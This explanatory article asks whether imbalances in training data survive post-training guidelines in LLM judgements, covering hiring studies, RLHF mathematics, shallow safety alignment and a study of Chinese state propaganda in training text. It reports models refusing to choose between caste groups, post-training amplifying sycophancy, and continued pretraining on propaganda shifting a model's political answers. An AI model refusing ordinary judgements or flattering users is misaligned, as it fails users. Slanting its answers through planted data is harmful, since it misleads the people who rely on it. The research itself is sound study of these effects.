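# Do biases in training data carry through into an AI model's judgements when it has been given guidelines?

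## What does the claim say?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on collections of text in which some groups, places and opinions appear far more often than others, or are described more favourably. Developers then add guidelines meant to keep the models fair. People now use these models to look up facts and also to make judgements, such as which applicant to interview, how good an essay is, or whether a government is doing well. One hypothesis is that the guidelines change a model's explicit statements about groups but leave its ratings roughly as the training text shaped them.

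Two experiments show the kind of behaviour that prompts the idea. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI vendor Enkrypt AI describe asking a model whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee. Brahmins are at the top of India's caste order and Chamars are at the bottom. The model refuses to choose. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same CV, one under a woman's identity and one under a man's. Work history, education and skills matched word for word, but a few descriptive words changed along with the name ("understanding" for her, "technical" for him). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated a salary $899 higher for the man, averaged over 2,484 CVs.

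These results come from different models, so they don't show that one model behaves both ways. Refusals were also rarer than the temple example suggests. Kumar and colleagues counted them on 16.1% of such questions across seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was given both sorts of test, and it refused 22.9% of the open choices between groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested it on job applications that differed only in the name and found no detectable gap by race or gender. Claude Haiku 4.5, also in both studies, slightly favoured applicants with distinctively Black names.

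### How a model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict text by processing billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a request to rank two job applicants, it may add a third applicant instead of ranking them.

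Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Developers then use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. Often they use these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in July 2026 that post-training was meant to bring Claude Opus 5 in line with the values in a written constitution, and that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between answers. So human opinion enters a second time at this stage, through a smaller and more targeted set of data.

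Two further controls operate outside training and don't change the model's weights, the numerical connection strengths that training adjusts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. Gao and colleagues used one to tell each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no. An output filter is separate software that checks an answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

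### Where the surface ends

A surface guideline is a rule that someone applies after pretraining to govern a model's outputs. Written instructions and output filters are clear examples. People usually include training a model to refuse certain requests, but the word "surface" fits this less well, because refusal training changes the model's weights through the same procedures that teach it everything else it learns after pretraining.

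The argument for calling all of post-training shallow goes back to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training mostly selects a format for using them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that its supporters have meant different things by it. Some mean that a model needs few examples to adapt (a thousand can be enough), some that few of its weights need to change (under 1% with certain methods), and some that a well-designed prompt will do with no change at all. Their own yardstick covers all of these. It is the length of the shortest program P that, with access to the model's weights θ, reaches a score δ on a task T:

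C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

By this measure, adaptation can be very small. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. But base models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their performance levelled off. Post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude, which is a substantial change. Size is also a poor guide to effect, because reversing the sign of one criterion takes almost no information but can reverse a ranking.

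Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity, told the two apart well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made those answers worse on average. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes, fell by 0.34. On true and false statements containing negations, however, post-training improved the answers of several base models that had done poorly. Post-training mainly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer, which seems to support the "surface" view. But in the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the weights responsible were in the early layers of the network, far from the output.

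Whether the claim is true can depend on what counts as a guideline. If all post-training counts, removing a single bias through post-training is enough to disprove the claim that guidelines cannot correct biases from the data. If only instructions, filters and refusal training count, the claim could still be true when some other kind of training removed the bias. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates the effects of guidelines from those of other training, although outsiders can rarely tell which part of a commercial model's post-training caused a change.

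### Three ways for data to be lopsided

Dataset bias here means an imbalance in who or what appears in the training text, what the text associates with them, or which side it favours.

American English is a clear example of unequal representation. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and counted them in public training data. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the total in each of six pretraining corpora, and American forms were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets. Their share was among the highest in data for teaching safety preferences, at 87%. Asking a model for British English makes its output more British but does not reliably remove the American default.

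Training data can contain stereotyped associations even when it mentions women at least as often as men. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training text. Female words outnumber male ones in that data by 7.7%, but in passages mentioning 15 selected occupations, the researchers found most of the occupations associated mainly with men.

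The third form is a slant of opinion. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training sets of three model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every one. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1 in the most even set and 6.3 to 1 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Political documents of either leaning made up only about 5% of the pretraining samples and 2.5% of the post-training ones. Ceron and colleagues call the opinions that models express "stance" rather than "bias", since many readers take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. The same caution applies to training data, because finding an imbalance doesn't settle whether an even split would be better.

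### Judgements with no answer key

An evaluative judgement is an output that rates, ranks, selects or recommends, such as a score for a CV, a grade for an essay or a verdict on a government. Unlike a factual answer, it often can't be checked against an agreed correct verdict. For example, a CV has no true score, and if a model puts an applicant's salary at $62,000, there is no correct figure to compare it with. Laubrock chose authorship as his test partly because every text has a known origin, which let him show that the models held information that their answers did not fully reflect.

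Researchers get round this by matching, which means holding everything about the applicant fixed except the cues to group membership, so that any consistent difference in the ratings must come from those cues. This shows that identity affected the judgement, but not which of the two ratings was right. The size of the effect also depends on which output is measured. Keita and colleagues found that salary estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male version of the applicant in all ten combinations of model and assigned role. The lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly more towards management for men, while the written rationales for women used more words for warmth and fewer for agency. They decline to treat any one of these as the correct measure of bias. Matching is harder still for governments, because two real governments never differ only in name.

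What counts as "unbiased" can depend on the standard used. Gadhia and colleagues compare the genders a model assigns to invented workers with US employment statistics. A model that matched those statistics exactly would be accurate by that standard, but stereotyped if the standard were an equal split between men and women.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The strong form of the hypothesis is that no guideline a developer adds can correct the imbalance in the training data, so the model's judgements stay biased in the same way. The weak form is that guidelines do correct the bias, but only when something triggers them, typically a question that resembles a test for prejudice. The weak form draws on a distinction from psychology between explicit bias, which shows when someone asks a model openly about groups, and implicit bias, which shows in associations or choices when the question does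 not look like a bias test. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported finding models with little explicit bias but a lot of implicit bias, and compared them to people who sincerely endorse equality but still act on stereotypes.

A single guideline that balanced a single judgement would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute, because a defender can wait to see whether the guideline worked before deciding whether the prompt triggered it, and so explain away any failure. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance which prompts count as triggers.

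Both forms of the claim assume that pretraining creates the bias and that the bias lasts. Some evidence supports this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that crossed pretrained models with different instruction data. The resulting patterns of cognitive bias (systematic errors of reasoning, not social prejudice) depended far more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. For social stereotypes, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that post-training in three model families largely preserved the biases' internal location and modestly changed their strength.

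The rival accounts give later training a bigger part. It may overwrite the bias, reverse it, or be where the bias comes from in the first place. Each predicts a different pattern of results:

| Account | Base model | After later training, when the question is openly about groups | After later training, when the group is only incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong form | Tilted like the data | Ratings keep the tilt, even if the model refuses or talks fairly | Same tilt |
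| Weak form | Tilted like the data | Balanced | Tilt returns |
| Overwriting | Tilted like the data | Balanced | Balanced |
| Reversal | Tilted like the data | Tilted the other way | Tilted the other way |
| Later training as the source | Roughly balanced | Tilted | Tilted, in a direction that follows the post-training data |

Hiring provides a striking example of reversal. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with distinctively White names by 2.1 percentage points, while every later model they tested showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. But they compared finished products and included only one model from 2023, so crediting the change to post-training is an inference.

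The clearest example of later training as the source of a bias is geopolitical. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that in six of seven laboratories, post-training moved a model's preferences towards the developer's own country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, looks similar. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), four of five base models gave way to misleading cues at most 4% as often as their post-trained versions did. However, the base models already had a faint internal trace of the tendency, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold, so calling post-training the source may be too strong.

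Biases need not all follow the same account. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring study of base and post-trained models, post-training shrank a callback gap of roughly 7% to 1% or less in two model families, which looks like overwriting. It also lowered callbacks for older applicants in eight of ten models, which looks like a new bias. More than one account can also apply to a single bias. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write about workers of unstated gender and found that each stage of post-training made the model more likely to write the worker as a woman, until the odds were about three times those of the base model. Yet the occupational stereotypes survived, with the jobs keeping their order from least to most likely to be given to a woman. A study that measured only the overall odds or only this order would have reached the wrong conclusion about which account the evidence supports.

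A base model may also look neutral only because it didn't answer the question. Gadhia and colleagues dealt with this by giving the base model the opening of a story to continue and giving the later versions an instruction. This gets a usable answer from every version, but the base model and the later versions no longer receive the same prompt.

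## How could an imbalance in the data get past a guideline?

Suppose a model has to choose between two applicants for an engineering job, a man and a woman with equally good CVs. In the text it learned from, 80% of sentences about an engineer refer to a man. We can use this invented example to follow the 80% figure from the training text to the final choice. Some of the steps are mathematical, and others are guesses that only experiments can settle.

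### From frequency to probability

During pretraining, the model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then applies a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If a fraction f of the sentences continue with "he" and the rest with "she", and the model gives "he" a probability of q, the average penalty is

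L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest when q equals f. With f at 0.8, it is 0.50 for a model that assigns a probability of 80%, 0.69 for one that assigns 50% and 0.93 for one that assigns 99%. A model therefore predicts the corpus worse if it is even-handed or if it exaggerates the imbalance. This follows mathematically for an ideal model that has seen each sentence opening many times, but most prompts are new to real models, which have to generalise from similar text.

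In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) checked how closely a real model follows its corpus. They used OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, and counted male and female words in sentences that named any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The base model's output correlated strongly with these counts but was more lopsided, with an average distance from an even split of 35 percentage points, compared with 25 in the corpus. Some of that increase may be due to the counting method, because the researchers discarded any output that mentioned both men and women. Of the two post-trained versions, one came closer to an even split than the corpus, at 21 points, and the other over-represented women in most occupations.

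The gap between describing engineers and choosing one is larger. Training text has plenty of sentences about male engineers, but probably very few in which someone compares two matched applicants and picks the man. In an explainer on AI guardrails, Tang suggests that if "rock" is more common in text than "paper" or "scissors", a model may play it too often, even if it has learned that each move wins a third of the time. The same could happen with applicants. But the penalty doesn't require an 80/20 association to become an 80/20 preference between people. The preference could be weaker, stronger or absent. The rest of the example assumes that it is 80/20, which is an empirical guess that the whole argument depends on.

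### From probability to choice

A model's output is a set of probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into words. Sampling draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the man gets the job in about 80 runs out of 100. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so he gets the job every time, and he still would if the probabilities were 60/40.

A setting called temperature, T, covers the range between these two options by raising the odds to the power 1/T. A 60/40 split, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 64/36 at a temperature of 0.7 and 88/12 at 0.2. Thaler and colleagues tried four decoding settings, including a temperature of 0.7, and found that the setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. They did not try greedy decoding, where the effect should be largest according to this arithmetic.

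*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) shows that decoding, the procedure a model uses to choose its words, can create a gender imbalance. The paper examines diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. On prompts where one such model, LLaDA, was about evenly split between a male and a female protagonist, 55% of the protagonists were male when it filled in one token at a time, and 80% were male when it filled in four at a time, which is faster. A decoding rule that settled the protagonist's gender first brought the figure down to 51–52%, even at the faster speed.

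Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, can also hide the effect of a guideline. If post-training moves the model from 80/20 in the man's favour to 60/40, it has removed most of the lean, but the model still picks the man every time. If it moves the model to 49/51, the model picks the woman every time. An auditor who sees only the final choices would report no progress in the first case and a complete reversal in the second.

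### What a reward does to the odds

In reward-based post-training, developers usually combine the reward model's scores with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that the new one doesn't lose its fluency. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the result has an exact formula. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it in essentially this form:

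π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.
- π_base(y | x) is the probability of that answer before this stage of training, and π_new(y | x) is its probability afterwards.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- β is a positive number that sets how much the reward counts against the penalty for moving away. Many papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, and the figures below are converted.
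- Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The "base" in the formula is whatever model enters this stage. In practice it has often been through supervised fine-tuning already.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a fixed prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, with the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives

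log π_new(y) = log π_base(y) + β · r(y) + constant

and taking exponentials gives the formula. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

With only two answers to compare, Z(x) cancels out. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to write the result as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

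log [π_new(A) / π_new(B)] = log [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] + β · [r(A) − r(B)]

The new lean is the old lean plus a push from the reward. In the hiring example, A is choosing the man and B is choosing the woman. The base odds of 80/20 are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. What happens next depends on how far the reward favours the woman:

| Push towards the woman, β · [r(B) − r(A)] | New log-odds for the man | Man / woman | Effect on the lean |
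|---|---|---|---|
| −1.39 (the reward favours the man) | 2.77 | 94 / 6 | Grows |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80 / 20 | Persists |
| 0.98 | 0.41 | 60 / 40 | Shrinks |
| 1.39 | 0 | 50 / 50 | Disappears |
| 2.77 | −1.39 | 20 / 80 | Reverses |

The row with no push is the best mathematical support for the hypothesis. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged whatever the value of β, so giving the reward more weight doesn't correct an imbalance between them. The rewards could easily be equal if the people who labelled the preference data never compared two answers that differed only in which applicant they chose. The reward model could also score the answer that picks the man higher, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value leanings from the models they are built on.

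The other rows show that it takes little to undo the lean. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two good answers, in which the one with the lower reward (0.75 against 1.0) started out 6.7 times as likely as the other. The formula predicted that the preference would flip once β passed about 7.6, and in the simulation it flipped somewhere between 6.7 and 10. Values of β used in practice are typically higher. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 10 to 100, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 1,000 as common.

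At a β of 10, a reward difference of 0.14 is enough to turn 80/20 into 50/50. Reward models normally learn this difference from how often people prefer one answer to the other. If a share p of the labels favours the woman, the difference is log [p / (1 − p)], so the model would reach 50/50 if 53.5% of the labels favoured her, and 20/80 if 57% did. The split would stay at 80/20 only if both answers earned the same reward. The mathematics therefore does not support the strong form of the hypothesis, that no guideline can correct the lean.

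These figures assume that training reaches its ideal end point, but developers often stop earlier. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal end point. The formula doesn't cover system prompts, output filters or supervised fine-tuning. At the ideal end point of supervised fine-tuning, the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of one on every prompt in the training data, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), so the base odds have no effect there.

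### When the guideline applies only sometimes

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the reward can push hard on one kind of prompt and not at all on another. Suppose that a question about whether men make better engineers triggers the guideline and a plain request to compare two CVs does not. If a quarter of cases trigger it, and it brings those to 50/50, the man's average share is

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 80% = 72.5%

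and the woman's is 27.5%. If the guideline overshoots to 20/80 whenever it is triggered, the average is 65/35. The same model can therefore keep its lean on most prompts and lose or reverse it on the rest. The average can't reveal this, because a weak push of 0.42 on every prompt would also give 72.5/27.5. To tell the two apart, a tester has to score the triggering prompts separately.

The figure of a quarter is made up. A correction learned on some prompts may spread to others. This has to be tested, but there is some reason to expect it, because a model uses the same weights for every prompt.

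Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas, each offering two actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models (GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model) to choose one side, and kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions, and the effect was about as strong for work and family as for the topics in training. It appeared for both sides of all six value dimensions, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. It also carried over to answers in the models' own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

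Training changed more than the models' default preference. As it continued, the models got worse at arguing for the other side when told to, and mostly they could no longer identify which answer matched that side. A little training on identifying the matching answer alone restored much of the lost ability and left the new default mostly in place.

This is good evidence that post-training can reverse a lean and that the reversal can spread to new topics, but it is weaker evidence about hiring. The conflict of values is obvious in every dilemma, whereas an applicant's sex is a detail in a CV. The training signal was also deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training mixes many goals. GPT-4.1 mini had already been trained as an assistant, so not every lean the experiment reversed came straight from pretraining.

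### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the reward formula to argue that a base model's bias can survive even a perfect reward model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward-based post-training.) They concentrate on the case where β is 1, in which the new odds are the base odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the base model favours the man by 4 to 1, but 70% of raters prefer the woman and the reward model captures this exactly. The man's odds become 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7 to 1, so the model still chooses him 63% of the time.

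The effect is most severe when the base model gives an answer practically zero probability. Zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero, so no reward can restore the answer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, because the minority's preferences almost disappear from the output. To look for the conditions that produce it, they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base probabilities of one answer relative to the other were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more spread out. Length may be the cause, because every extra word multiplies in another probability and makes a long answer less likely. If so, the result is weak evidence about a choice between two applicants, where the answers may differ by one name.

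At the larger values of β that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, collapse goes the other way, towards the answer most raters prefer. The formula raises the raters' odds to the power β, so if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the base model is neutral, a β of 10 makes that answer 99.9999% likely. The base model's lean barely changes this. If it favours the man 80/20 and the raters favour the woman 80/20, the woman's odds are 4¹⁰ divided by 4, or about 262,000 to 1. At a β of 1, the two preferences would cancel out. The formula therefore predicts that the data's lean could offset the raters' preference or have almost no effect, depending on β, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

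Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues, like Slocum and colleagues, attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, which favours the single best answer, and argues that the penalty limits the collapse. Both explanations can be right about the formula, because it contains both terms. The main dispute is over the remedy. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from how strongly the base model influences them. Dierking and colleagues let the developer state how often each perspective should appear and then train the model towards that distribution. In the hiring example, the developer would specify a 50/50 split directly instead of relying on a reward to produce it.

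### How deep does post-training go?

The argument so far has been about the strength of post-training. A separate argument is that post-training changes the form of an answer when it needs to change the associations behind it. This argument applies the superficial alignment hypothesis to bias. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, based the hypothesis on a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The experiment didn't test whether more training, or training aimed at a particular judgement, would change the underlying associations.

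The 1,000 examples included 13 that dealt with harmful or hostile requests, and the model then answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It was more likely to fail when the bad intent was only implied. These results fit the idea of a trigger, but with so few prompts they are a hint at most, and a developer today would use far more than 13 such examples.

Critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues recount. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of the improvement is superficial. They took Llama 2 base models and trained only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into word probabilities, to imitate the post-trained versions. This reproduced the whole gain in safety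 and in avoiding toxic language, but only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Refusing therefore appears to be a shallower skill than calculating. Chen and colleagues did not test ratings of people, so it's unclear whether a hiring judgement is more like refusing or calculating.

"Shallow" can also refer to position in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared post-trained models with their base models token by token and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of dangerous requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, without any safety training. The base model could already continue a refusal, so training only had to supply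 the opening.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can predict the rest with confidence, and training changes a model very little where its predictions are already good. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position (how much they respond to a small change in the weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The proof is sound, but its assumption holds only loosely in the two Llama models they measured, where the probabilities of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. At that level ε is 0.5 and the bound rules nothing out. The theorem therefore makes the explanation plausible for refusals but does not establish it.

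Newer training methods affect later parts of the answer more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe words between positions 20 and 100 nearly three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation did (9.0 against 3.3 on the paper's scale). *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On safety questions, the trained model differed strongly from its starting point throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general questions it hardly differed. Weak effects on later words need not mean that the model has stopped recognising harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that internal signs of this recognition become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, though they show up mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally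 opens the assistant's turn. The weak effect on later words is therefore a property of particular training methods, and developers can change it.

The evidence on token position is also a poor guide to ratings. If a hiring tool has to reply with "yes", "no" or a number, the first token is the whole judgement, and training that changes only first tokens could still correct it. The concern applies more to longer answers. A model could follow its guideline in an opening sentence about treating all applicants fairly, then write three paragraphs comparing them and fall back on its old associations by the time it names a winner. A reasoning model may give its verdict only after thousands of tokens. The experiments on position all used harmful requests, where the guideline calls for a refusal. A request to compare two applicants normally calls for an answer, so learning only how to begin a refusal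 would not teach a model which applicant to choose.

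## Can a slant in the data be traced into a model's answers?

An association in training text does not necessarily become a preference in a model's judgements. To find out whether it does, researchers need a slant they can recognise in the data and then look for in the answers. Government propaganda is suitable for two reasons. Newspapers and websites repeat official phrases word for word, so a computer can find the copies. Assessing a government is also a matter of judgement, with no agreed correct answer.

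Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) describe an early attempt to trace political opinions from training text into language models, and then into the models' mistakes at detecting hate speech and misinformation. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a much larger attempt. It reports six linked studies, five on China and one on 37 countries.

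### Official phrases in web text

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts news articles for both party and commercial newspapers to print. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 of these articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared them with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set built from web crawls. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, where 0 means they share none).

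About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. That is 41 times the number of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, where people had copied or reused the official wording. Counting by web address misses this reuse. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state media's own websites in another large crawl and found just 0.2% for Chinese.

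Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly whether it included the state's articles. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish those articles from other web text, gave five commercial models the first half of each, and counted near-copies of the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web. The official phrases were therefore probably in the training data. But a model that can complete a slogan may not favour the state's view in its answers, so this result does not show an effect on judgement.

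### Adding propaganda to a model

The ideal experiment would train one large model with the state's text and an identical one without it, which is far too expensive for a university team. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B instead, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese of any kind. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
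- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- general web documents of similar length, with the state's text taken out.

Each version then received the same training on English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. For each question, it judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

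After just 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy". The version trained on the same number of unscripted state articles answered that China is not an autocracy and described its system as a hybrid. The version trained on general web text still described China as autocratic.

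All three sets of text made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the effect comes from reading Chinese text in general. But the scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted coverage of similar events. General web text is also an imperfect control, because censors remove criticism from it and official wording gets into it, so part of its effect may also come from the state.

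The slant survived the instruction training, which taught the model to follow ordinary requests in English and wasn't designed to remove a political slant. This fits the idea that later training leaves a model's judgements alone, but the experiment shows only that generic post-training can leave a slant in place. It didn't test the effect of a guideline about political balance.

Waight and colleagues also note that their method is far from commercial practice. Llama 2 was trained on the state's articles last, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A model trained on much more Chinese text might also shift less. The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much.

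### The same question in two languages

The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, including English. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, roughly in line with how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the training articles.

This suggested a test for commercial models, whose training outsiders can't alter. If a slant comes from Chinese text, a model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that both in a pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing the language of the original prompt. On 70 questions about China, they picked the answer to the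 Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. Among OpenAI's models, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For both companies, the figure was higher for the larger model. The pattern also held for 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT.

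Those models date from 2023 and 2024. For the project's website, the team repeated three of the six studies on models current in 2026, and every model still gave answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed official phrases at substantially higher rates than the older ones had.

Translation could distort any comparison of this kind. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can introduce errors, some of which change a text's stance. But bad translation should also have affected the questions that weren't about China, and the raters found no difference on those.

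The gap doesn't show which of the two answers is slanted, because English-language writing about China isn't neutral either. It also doesn't separate the effect of the state's articles from that of everything else written in Chinese. The Llama experiment helps separate them, but only for a small model. The guidelines could also explain part of the gap. If developers did most of their work on political balance in English, which seems likely for American companies, that work could have less effect on answers in Chinese.

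Waight and colleagues accept that a company could close the gap by extensive fine-tuning or by translating every question behind the scenes. They argue that this would remove "just a visible symptom" and leave the state's influence in place. That may be true of translation, since the English answers could carry some of the influence too, but it is less obvious for fine-tuning. If further training made a model's verdicts on China the same in every language and consistent with some agreed standard, it would be hard to say what influence on its judgements remained.

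### Beyond China

The cross-national study covers 37 countries, chosen because each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. A country's own media therefore probably supply much of a model's training text about that country in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, on which a higher score means a freer press.

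For countries with less press freedom, the models gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly harsher in the national language. In the repeat on 2026 models, press freedom and this tilt towards the government correlated at −0.89 across 38 countries.

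That is a very strong correlation, but countries with controlled media differ from the rest in many other ways. Some have languages with little text online, and a model that knows a language poorly might give bland, polite answers. The researchers checked this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, so the model isn't generally nicer in those languages. The original pattern also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. These checks can't separate the effect of articles a government controls from the effect of caution among everyone else who writes under that government.

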